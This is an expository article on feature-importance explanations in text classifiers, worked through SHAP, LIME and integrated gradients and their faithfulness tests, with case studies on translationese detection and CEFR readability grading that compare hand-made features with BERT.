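# Feature-Importance Explanations in Text Classifiers: Hand-Made, Lexical and Learned Features Compared

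## Features, importance scores, and what makes an explanation faithful or readable

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, and written by a person or by a machine. A feature-importance explanation gives a number to each of several features, which are measurable properties of the text, to show how far each one pushed the classifier towards or away from a particular decision. Developers use these explanations to look for faults in a classifier, and people affected by a decision may want one as a reason for it. How much either group learns depends heavily on what the features are.

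If a classifier labels the restaurant review "The soup was good and the waiter remembered us" positive, that label could be explained in several ways. One explanation could be based on length, because the review has only nine words and short reviews in the dataset tend to be positive. Another could put nearly all the weight on the word "good". If the classifier uses yes-or-no questions written by a language model, the most important feature might be "Does the reviewer praise the staff?", with the answer yes. In a neural network, it might be unit 2,117 of a hidden layer, which had the value 3.4 and which nobody has named. Each explanation pairs a feature with a number and could be an exact account of what some classifier did, but they are not equally useful to a person who wants to know why the review was labelled positive.

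### Three kinds of feature

In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 papers from the field's main conferences and found that 29 explained predictions by feature importance. Their division of features into three types is the usual one. Hand-made features, which they call "manual", are properties that people design and a fixed rule computes, such as average word length. Lexical features are the presence or count of a word, a word piece or an n-gram (a sequence of n adjacent words). Latent features are quantities that a neural network learns in its internal layers. The yes-or-no question about the staff fits none of these types well. It has a name, like a hand-made feature, but a language model both writes and answers the question, so no fixed rule computes its value.

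In the same passage, Danilevsky and colleagues write that text-based features are "inherently more interpretable by humans than general features". They suggest this may be why explanations that highlight words had become so common, but they cite no experiment to support the claim. They had little to cite, since 32 of the 50 papers evaluated their explanations informally or not at all. Another 12 compared them with some ground truth, and 9 asked people (a few did both).

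A word such as "good" is easier to read than a latent feature labeled only "unit 2,117", but the advantage of words is less clear when the latent feature comes with a written description or when the list of words runs into the thousands. Understanding a word also doesn't tell a reader how the classifier used it. Testing whether words make explanations easier to understand requires explaining decisions on the same task with different kinds of features and measuring what people learn from each.

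The features in an explanation need not be the ones the classifier uses, which complicates all such comparisons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separated the two deliberately. Their method shows people which words mattered even if the classifier uses word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and mean nothing to a reader. This makes the explanation readable but adds a translation step that can go wrong. They also concede that some behaviour can't be translated well. In their example, an image classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no list of image regions can express that because the tone is in every region.

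### From a classifier to a list of scores

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a sentiment classifier has three features: the word "good" with weight +1.5, the word "not" with weight −0.5, and the two-word sequence "not good" with weight −2.5. The text "not good" contains all three, so each has the value 1, and the total, called the logit, is 1.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 = −1.5. The logistic function converts this logit into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82 that the text is negative.

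The importance of a feature is then its weight times its value, which gives +1.5, −0.5 and −2.5. These three numbers are the whole computation. Many classifiers replace the ones and zeros with TF-IDF values, which are word counts scaled down for words that appear in most documents, and the same multiplication works there.

Neural networks offer no such list of weights, so researchers have built procedures that work the scores out afterwards. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the output of the model is the payoff. The score of feature *i* is

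$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every subset that lacks *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. The bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is an average: let the features arrive in every possible order, and record what each one adds when its turn comes.

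The classifier above is small enough to do this by hand, with the two words of the text as players and the logit as payoff. If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.5, and "good" then contributes −1.0 by moving the total from −0.5 to −1.5. If "good" is added first, it contributes +1.5, and "not" then contributes −3.0 by moving the total from +1.5 to −1.5. The averages are −1.75 for "not" and +0.25 for "good", which sum to the full text's logit of −1.5, as they should. These scores don't show the weight of the two-word feature separately, because half of it went to each word.

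Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output; a feature that counts as missing must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. But the proof leaves open what "missing" means. SHAP fills in missing features with their average effect over a set of data, and for a linear model with independent features the score becomes

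$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-E[x_j])$$

that is, the weight times the distance from the average value. If "good" occurs in 40% of all reviews, its presence scores 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and its absence scores −0.6. A reader may be surprised to find a word in the explanation that is not in the text, but the arithmetic is in order.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, takes another route. It deletes random words from the text, runs the classifier on each damaged copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

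$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is a damaged copy of the text, *z′* records which words remain in it, *π* is the weight for closeness to the original, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is a hard limit on the number of words. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. The text "not good" has only four copies (both words, either word, neither), and an equally weighted fit to their logits again gives −1.75 and +0.25. However, the fitted model gives the full text a logit of −0.875, while the classifier gives −1.5. Giving the original more weight narrows that gap but doesn't close it. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights makes the regression return the Shapley values exactly, but LIME's default weights are different.

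Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. On its own it can mislead, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 it rises by 0.993, almost its full range, yet at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034, because the curve has already flattened out. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

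$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the outputs at *x* and *x′*. In practice, programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. In language models, the usual baseline replaces each word with a vector of zeros.

The choice of baseline can change even the sign of a word's score. In the small classifier, let the presence of each word run from 0 to 1 and treat "not good" as the product of the two. Starting from an empty text, integrated gradients gives −1.75 to "not" and +0.25 to "good", the same as the Shapley value. Starting from the text "not", it gives 0 to "not" and −1.0 to "good", since adding "good" to "not" makes the text worse. "Good" has now received +1.5, +0.25 and −1.0, and all three scores are correct because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude that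 no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Attention is another kind of score that takes less computation. It is the set of weights a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) uses to mix information from different words. However, very different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

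The weights in a linear classifier are a built-in explanation, because the importance comes straight from the model. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are post-hoc explanations, because a separate procedure calculates importance after the model has made its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against trusting built-in explanations and doubting post-hoc ones by default. They argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, and they use attention as a cautionary example, since many researchers took it for a built-in explanation before others cast doubt on it. A linear classifier passes this check trivially, provided the explanation uses the classifier's own features.

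### Faithfulness, and what happens when something is deleted

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, whether or not the explanation looks sensible. Researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness because nobody can directly observe what a large network did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes the matter as still open because these measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

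Jacovi and Goldberg traced the faithfulness tests in use to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which underlies highlighted words and lists of scores, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. "Not good" violates independence because "not" changes what "good" contributes, so a separate score for each word fits the phrase poorly.

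If certain words carried the decision, deleting them should change it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, turned this idea into two measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and *r* the part of the text that the explanation ranks highest. Then

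$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the important part of the text is removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important part is kept, and it should be small or even negative, so a low sufficiency score means that the passage was sufficient. Because importance scores rank words instead of selecting a passage, DeYoung and colleagues compute each measure for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words and average the results.

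With the classifier from before, every outcome can be worked out exactly:

| What goes | What the classifier still has | Logit | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "not", "good", "not good" | −1.5 | 0.82 | – |
| Only the two-word feature | "not", "good" | +1.0 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Both words of the text | nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| The word "not" | "good" | +1.5 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
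| The word "good" | "not" | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The measured importance of "not good" depends on whether one removes the feature or the text. Setting the two-word feature to zero and leaving the others alone lowers confidence by 0.55. Deleting the two words from the text lowers it by 0.32, because this also removes the two single-word features, which together had been lowering confidence. The classifier, the text and the formula are the same in both rows. Deleting more text can also have less effect, since deleting "not" alone lowers confidence twice as much as deleting both words.

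Sufficiency can give a good score to an input that no text could produce. With only the two-word feature "not good" kept, the logit is −2.5 and the probability of "negative" is 0.924, so sufficiency is 0.818 − 0.924 = −0.106, an excellent score. But any text containing "not good" also contains "not" and "good".

Comparing kinds of features poses a serious problem because they cannot all be deleted in the same way. A researcher can delete a word from a text, but can remove average word length only by rewriting the text, which changes much else too. Researchers can set a latent feature to zero inside the network, but usually no edit to the text has exactly the same effect. If one kind of feature has higher comprehensiveness than another, the difference may come from how the features were deleted.

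Even when the features are all words, removing them to test an explanation can be misleading. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that the two common methods, deleting a word and replacing it with a blank, can both produce inputs unlike anything the model met in training, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handled the original text. One remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new model each time, but this takes a lot of computation, and the result reflects the new model as much as the old one. Different faithfulness measures also do not reliably agree on which explanation is best.

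A prediction can have more than one correct explanation. Camburu describes a toy model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", but the smallest set of words that yields the same output is just "nice". One can defend the Shapley values because "good" would have kept the score at 0.6 had "nice" been absent, and the smallest set because the model returns 0.7 without checking for "good". Both explanations describe the model correctly, so a test that treats one as the truth will mark the other as unfaithful.

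The clearest tests of faithfulness use a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small models that work with words, but weaker evidence for networks that do not. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness will probably never be found, because explanations simplify and so lose something. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

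### A true score under the wrong name

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still mislead if a feature's name does not match what the feature detects. Suppose someone examines unit 2,117 and labels it "praise for staff". The classifier did use the unit, and the unit's importance score is correct. But of 100 texts on which the unit is active, only 55 praise the staff, and the rest merely contain the word "remembered". The reader now holds a false belief about the classifier, and no deletion test would reveal it, because deletion tests check the importance score and not the label. Description accuracy is how well a feature's name or description matches the texts on which the feature is active, and in this example it is low.

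The match between a feature's name and what it measures is close to perfect for hand-made features, because the name states the rule, although some names suggest more than the rule measures (a count of long words called "sophistication", for example). The match is nearly as good for lexical features. The feature "good" is active when the word is present, and the only risk is that a reader assumes the word was meant as praise. For yes-or-no questions, the match depends entirely on whether the language model answers the question that the reader sees. Latent features have no names, so anyone who wants to interpret them has to write descriptions afterwards. This is also true of the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

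### Readable is not the same as convincing

Readability is how easily a person can understand and use an explanation. It depends on the features, the length of the explanation and the kind of score. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model with hundreds or thousands of active features is not usefully interpretable, even though anyone can inspect each weight. A Shapley value is a weighted average over every subset of the other features, and Camburu suspects that people look only at its sign and whether it is larger than the neighbouring values.

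Researchers often treat readability and plausibility as the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people; DeYoung and colleagues measure it as agreement with the passages that people marked as reasons. An explanation can be very readable but implausible, and that may be when it is most useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that some of its predictions rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. The explanation is easy to read, but a header word is not a convincing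 reason to call a post atheist. A test of agreement with human reasons would have given the explanation a low score, even though it revealed a flaw in the classifier.

Measures of faithfulness and of agreement with human judgment can also rank explanations differently. On the movie reviews in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used attention and LIME to score the words for one neural classifier of the time. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure of how well a ranking puts the marked words first, where random scores got 0.259). But it was somewhat less faithful by the deletion test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. On sufficiency, the two methods were almost level. On two of the seven datasets, however, LIME scored higher on both agreement and comprehensiveness.

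### How to test whether people can use an explanation

One test is to show people the text and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg call this forward simulation, crediting the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and treat it as a check on faithfulness. They reason that an explanation that leads people to the wrong output cannot have described the model well. The test is at least as much a check on readability, since people will also fail if the explanation is accurate but they cannot follow it, and a poor result is not enough to tell which problem caused it. A good result may not depend on the explanation, because a person can guess the output for an obviously positive review from the text alone. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group that sees only the text.

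Finding errors is closer to what developers need. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier with a second version, trained on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). They then recruited people online who knew something about religion but little about machine learning, with 100 in each condition, and showed them both classifiers' explanations for six documents, with six words each. The participants did well at picking the version that would work better in the real world, even though it had the lower test accuracy.

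In a follow-up, similar recruits read explanations of the bad classifier and struck out words that seemed irrelevant. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. The retrained classifiers did considerably better on the web pages. These results cover word-based explanations of a word-based classifier, with a fault that was easy to spot in a list of words. The same people might not have found a fault in how words combine.

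An explanation can help users with a task without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. User studies therefore measure usefulness, and faithfulness must be tested separately.

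Latent features need one more test, because their descriptions come from outside the model. A reader who has only a feature's description predicts which new texts the feature will be active on. The simulation score measures how well those predictions match the feature's real activity. It measures the description's accuracy rather than its readability, though the reader must understand the description to apply it. A low score may mean that the description is bad, or that the feature responds to something with no short description. The reader is now usually a language model, which makes it possible to score thousands of features, but a person may not be able to apply a description that a language model can.

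## Translated or original text: exchanging hand-made and learned features

Translations differ slightly from texts written directly in the same language, even when the translator is a professional. Linguists call these differences translationese, without meaning it as a criticism. A common way to study them is to train a classifier to tell, for example, translated German from original German, and then examine which features separate the two. Linguists need the explanation more than the label because they want to test theories about how translators write.

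Lapshinova-Koltunski and Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Lexicogrammatical and Discursive Features in Translation and Interpreting*, describe four tendencies that researchers look for. Translators may reproduce patterns of the source language (shining-through), follow the habits of the target language too closely (normalisation), spell out what the original left implicit (explicitation), or use simpler language (simplification). Features for such research should be frequent, independent of subject matter and easy to interpret. Average word length meets all three conditions and relates directly to simplification. The name "Barcelona" is even easier to interpret, but it depends on subject matter, since a text can mention Barcelona whether or not it is a translation.

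In *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) computed 108 hand-made features for paragraphs of about 80 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Word length, paragraph length and variety of vocabulary test for simplification. The shares of nouns, adverbs and other parts of speech test for shining-through, and the share of common n-grams tests for normalisation. But 60 of the features are probabilities and related scores from small language models, such as how surprising a paragraph's sequence of parts of speech is when read backwards. These are hand-made too, but few readers would find them easy to interpret.

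Pylypenko and colleagues gave the features to a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier whose boundary is placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. They compared it with BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018 that was the starting point for many text classifiers of the time. Across six combinations of German, English and Spanish, BERT's accuracy was 18 to 25 percentage points higher.

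The SVM's weights are a built-in explanation, but they were hard to interpret. When the data mixed all three languages, paragraph length had the largest weight, and most of the other top features were log probabilities of the paragraph. A log probability adds up over the words, so it is largely another measure of length, and large weights on such features can cancel each other out. The weights also come from a classifier that was right only 58.9% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

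To test whether the hand-made features could explain BERT's predictions, Pylypenko and colleagues fitted a separate regression from each feature to BERT's predicted probability. The relation was statistically significant for 56 of the 108 features, but each explained very little of the variation. The significant features were also almost exactly those that correlate with the true labels. Any classifier that is right 90% of the time would show the same correlations, whatever features it used, so Pylypenko and colleagues left open whether BERT uses anything like these features.

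### The exchange

BERT's lead could have come from its features, from the way it turns features into a decision, or from both. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities in *Explaining Translationese* by exchanging features between the two systems. They used 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originally written in German and half translated from Spanish. The SVM with the 108 hand-made features reached 73.2%. BERT, first trained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on this task, reached 92.2%.

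BERT processes a paragraph in 12 layers, condenses the result into 768 numbers, and turns these into a label with a final linear layer. An SVM can easily replace that final layer and use the 768 numbers, which are latent features, as its input. The SVM reached 92.0% both with all 768 numbers and with the 108 left after a standard compression, so BERT's advantage did not come from having more features.

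Giving hand-made features to BERT is harder than the reverse, because BERT takes a sequence of word vectors as input, while the hand-made features are a single list of 108 numbers. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues first gave the features to BERT's final layer alone. They then replaced BERT's word input with two small layers that expand the 108 numbers into a sequence of vectors, and trained the whole network.

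| Features | Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 108 hand-made | SVM | 73.2 |
| 108 hand-made | BERT's final layer alone | 72.0 |
| 108 hand-made, expanded to 80 vectors | All of BERT, trained from scratch | 72.8 |
| 108 hand-made, expanded to 80 vectors | All of BERT, starting from its pre-trained weights | 68.0 |
| 768 learned by fine-tuned BERT | BERT's final layer | 92.2 |
| 768 learned by fine-tuned BERT | SVM | 92.0 |
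| The same, compressed to 108 | SVM | 92.0 |

Accuracy depends on the features and hardly changes with the classifier. The rows with hand-made features are the stronger evidence for this. Fine-tuning had already arranged BERT's 768 numbers so that a linear layer could separate the classes, so an SVM with a linear boundary was almost certain to do well on them. It was less predictable that a 12-layer network would do no better than the SVM on the 108 hand-made features, since it could have found combinations that a linear classifier misses. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, also did no better, reaching 72.3%. The information needed to raise accuracy to 92% does not seem to be in those 108 features.

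Other hand-made features might capture more of the information that distinguishes translated from original text. In the 2021 experiments on German and Spanish, an SVM that used only the 1,000 most frequent sequences of three parts of speech reached 80.3%, compared with 76.2% for the 108 features and 94.4% for BERT.

### Frozen and unfrozen networks

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues also took an untrained BERT, trained it to predict the 108 hand-made features from the text, and then used it to classify texts as translated or original. When they froze all but the final layer, the classifier could use only what the network had learned from predicting the features, and accuracy was just 59.6%. When every weight could change, accuracy rose to 89.3%, the same as for a BERT trained from scratch on the classification task alone.

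They repeated the test with only the first six layers prepared. With those layers frozen, accuracy was 67.5%, even though the six layers above them could still learn. Unfreezing all the layers raised accuracy to 89.0%, so BERT did well only when it could form its own features from the words.

An SVM trained on the frozen network's output reached 74.9%, compared with 59.6% for BERT's own final layer. The network had therefore learned information from the hand-made features that the final layer failed to use. Both classifiers are linear, so the 15-point difference in this one case is probably due to how the final layer was trained.

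### Place names, bullet points and past tenses

To find out what two versions of BERT had learned, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues scored each token with integrated gradients. They averaged the scores over the test set and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each class in each version.

Many of the words were place names. "Nicaragua", "Colombia" and "Bilbao" pushed the pre-trained BERT towards "translated", and "Stuttgart" pushed it towards "original". In the unfrozen BERT that had first learned the hand-made features, "Barcelona" and "Spanien" (Spain) pushed towards "translated". Spanish speakers in the Parliament talk about Spain more often than German speakers do, so these names help predict the label but are not evidence of how translators write. "Virus", "Soja" (soy) and "Clinton" look like topics that happened to come up in one half of the data.

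The bullet point was among the top two tokens for originals in both models, probably because of how the corpus was compiled. The semicolon pointed to translations. That could be an accident of the data, or Spanish writers may join clauses with semicolons more often and translators may have kept them. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the importance scores alone.

Other tokens fit a linguistic theory better. Both models gave high scores to simple past forms such as "sagte" (said). German speakers often prefer the perfect tense in conversation, and translators who worked from transcripts of speeches may have chosen the simple past because it is more common in writing.

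These explanations revealed a fault that the accuracy figure didn't show, much as LIME did with the message headers in the newsgroup posts. But they don't show how much of BERT's lead came from the fault, because a token can have a high average score and still be too rare to affect many decisions.

### How much topic contributed

Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, tried to put a number on it, using the same German paragraphs. They began without assuming which topics mattered. A topic model sorted the paragraphs into groups by content, with no knowledge of which were translations. If every paragraph then gets the majority label of its group, the share of correct labels is

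$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}\max\bigl(|t\cap O|,\;|t\cap T|\bigr)$$

where *M* is the number of paragraphs, *t* runs over the topics, and *O* and *T* are the originals and the translations. With two topics of equal size, one three-quarters original and the other three-quarters translated, the result is 0.75. If both topics are half and half, it is 0.5.

Borah and colleagues tried an older topic model with 2 to 500 topics and a newer one that settled on 207. The results ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. They propose treating 0.62 as a "topic floor", so that a classifier would have to beat 62% rather than 50% to be credited with detecting translationese.

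They describe 0.62 as an upper bound on what topic could contribute, because BERT may not use the topics at all and some of the topics may reflect real translationese. The topic models sort by words, and translators may favour certain words. Chance also accounts for part of the figure. 207 random groups of equal size would score about 0.53, because small groups are rarely split exactly in half. But the bound applies only to the topics these models found, and a finer division of the subject matter might predict more. Still, 62% is far below BERT's 92% accuracy, so topics of this kind cannot explain most of it.

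Borah and colleagues next measured how much BERT relied on names, a known problem. They used a separate program to replace the names of places, people and organisations with the labels "location", "person" and "organisation", and trained and tested BERT with and without the replacements. Accuracy was 92% with names in both the training and test data, 90% with names masked only in the test data, and 89% with names masked in both. The names that the program found therefore accounted for about three points of BERT's 19-point lead over the SVM.

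That estimate is rough because the program found only 42% of the names in 800 hand-checked sentences from the Parliament, and 35% of what it marked was wrong. Missed names make the effect look too small, while wrongly masked words may make it look too large. After masking, "Alpen" (the Alps) was still the second-highest token for originals. The highest was the bullet point, which was not masked, so the effect of formatting remained unmeasured. Past-tense verbs now filled much of the list for translations.

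Borah and colleagues also replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a smaller BERT on the resulting sequences. It reached 78%. Because this removes all place names and topic words, the result is good evidence that translated German differs in grammar as well as in content. The SVM achieved a similar result in 2021 by counting sequences of three parts of speech. On grammar alone, then, the neural network had no visible advantage over a much simpler model with readable features, and its advantage with full text came from the words.

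Words can reflect translationese as well as topic, and other evidence suggests that BERT learned some of both. When Pylypenko and colleagues trained BERT on translations from Spanish and tested it on translations from English, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 76.6%, still above the 71.5% for the SVM trained on translations from English. Spanish place names could not have helped BERT in that test, although German ones could still have helped it identify the originals. In *A Representation Learning Based Approach to the Study of Translationese*, Dutta Chowdhury (2024) compared word embeddings built from original and translated texts. The influence of the source language was strongest when she used the words themselves, but it remained when she replaced them with parts of speech or categories of meaning.

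### Does BERT learn the hand-made features?

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggest that the hand-made features are a subset, perhaps a partial one, of what BERT learns by itself. Their main evidence is a comparison of the BERT trained from scratch with the unfrozen BERT that had first learned to predict the hand-made features. Both reached 89.3% and gave similar integrated-gradients scores to the words of the sample paragraphs. If learning the hand-made features first had added anything that BERT doesn't normally find, the two models would probably have differed. The scores of the model that learned these features first also settled early in fine-tuning, which could mean that the features gave it a useful start.

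However, these results are equally compatible with BERT discarding the hand-made features. A network that loses what it learned in preparation should end up with the same accuracy as one that had no preparation, and with similar scores. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues mention this possibility, and write that fine-tuning "dissolves" the earlier information. The frozen network's scores were very different from those of the BERT trained from scratch, with some overlap, which could happen whether BERT uses the hand-made features along with much else or uses none of them.

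Integrated gradients shows which words mattered but not what the network computed from them. A long compound noun could get the same high score in two networks, even if one used its length and the other its meaning.

A more direct test would try to recover each hand-made feature from the internal activity of the BERT trained from scratch. If that failed, the features would not be a subset of what BERT had learned. Even if the features could be recovered, BERT might not use them, so the next step would be to remove that information and measure how far accuracy fell. Dutta Chowdhury used an algorithm for this kind of removal, but applied it to translationese as a whole in embeddings. Another test would give an SVM both sets of features, because any clear gain over 92.0% would mean that the hand-made features contain information BERT's lack. Without such tests, the evidence supports only the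 weaker claim that preparing BERT on hand-made features does not make it more accurate.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

If the neural advantage came mainly from topic, the gap should close when both classes have the same content. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the same English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. On new passages from the same novel, a BERT-type neural classifier reached 95.0% and an SVM with linguistic features 71.0%. The gap was as large as before, although topic could not have helped. But this is a different task, since both classes are translations and the prompts deliberately exaggerated the contrast.

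The neural classifier's lead over the SVM shrank from 24 points to 5 when the passages came from other genres and a different language model translated them. The neural classifier fell to 68.9% and the SVM to 63.8%. Liu and colleagues think the neural classifier had learned patterns specific to one genre. Learned features don't have to be this fragile, however. Liu and colleagues' own method scores a text by how much more probable it is under a model trained on literal translations than under one trained on idiomatic ones. It still reached 90.5% on the hardest Chinese test, though this figure benefited from choosing the best cut-off for each test set. The method gives only a single number for the whole text, so a linguist learns how literal a translation is but not which features make it so.

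Hand-made features can also do far better than 73%, which was the limit of one feature set on short paragraphs. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a linear SVM on German from the European Parliament and reached 99.79%. Their texts were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 80, which makes feature frequencies more stable, and the translations came from English. They also used a richer feature set, including the frequency of each function word (words such as "and" or "also" that carry grammar more than content).

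The weights of this SVM are easy to read. The strongest sign of original German was frequent use of "auch" (also), with a weight of −0.327, while "äußerst" (extremely) pointed to translation with +0.200. These lexical features reveal little about topic, but they may still reflect accidents in the data. On a cleaner version of the corpus, limited to confirmed native speakers, accuracy fell to 96.66% for German and from 99.81% to 88.52% for Spanish. The cleaner version had fewer than half as many training texts, which may explain part of the fall. Valentini and colleagues also suspect noise in their main English dataset. The classifier trained on it labelled some English text from language models as translated, while the one trained on the cleaner data rarely did.

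People seem to notice different things from the classifier. In a small test with 60 sentences per language, native speakers who judged a sentence to be translated mostly pointed to odd words or combinations, and seldom to the frequency of common words. They had little choice, since nobody can tell from a single sentence that "auch" is too rare. A reader can understand the classifier's weight for "auch" but can't check it against the text in front of them.

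Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, chose an SVM with grammatical features over more accurate neural classifiers. She wanted to know whether passages that are harder to translate show more translationese, and she could not have found out with a classifier that might be responding to topic. She cites Borah and colleagues for this reason. On whole documents from the Parliament, neural classifiers exceeded 96% accuracy, while the SVM scored 82.3 for written German on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On single segments of about 26 words, the SVM scored only 60.9.

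Her features were readable, but they did not give a simple explanation. SHAP scores showed that the SVM relied mainly on combinations of features and that few were strong indicators on their own. In interpreted English speech, for example, infrequent personal pronouns pushed the SVM towards "translated", although pronoun frequency alone did not differ significantly between the two classes. The feature ranking also changed between segments and whole documents, and Kunilovskaya considers the document-level ranking more reliable.

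## Grading text difficulty: do transformers use the features that experts chose?

Teachers, publishers and course designers grade texts by difficulty so that learners get texts they can manage. A common scale is the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native readers. Programs that assign these levels have long relied on hand-made features, such as word length and sentence length, because much of what makes a text hard is easy to name and count. Transformers now assign levels more accurately, but explanations based on hand-made features apply to them only if they respond to the same properties of the text.

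Wong and Tanner (2026), in *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, tested this on 9,685 sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian that human raters had labelled with CEFR levels. They computed 141 hand-made features for each sentence, or 211 in English, which has more word lists available. They left out existing difficulty formulas because those already estimate difficulty. The traditional classifiers that used these features were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The neural models were XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, and one transformer made for each language, such as BERT for English.

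The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which punishes large errors more than small ones:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O* is the number of sentences with true level *i* and predicted level *j*, and *E* is the number expected from randomly shuffled predictions. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. An error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one.

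| Language | Kappa, best traditional | Kappa, best transformer | Accuracy, best traditional (%) | Accuracy, best transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.83 | 51 | 60 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.85 | 50 | 64 |
| French | 0.78 | 0.83 | 46 | 53 |
| Hindi | 0.77 | 0.83 | 45 | 54 |
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.86 | 44 | 56 |

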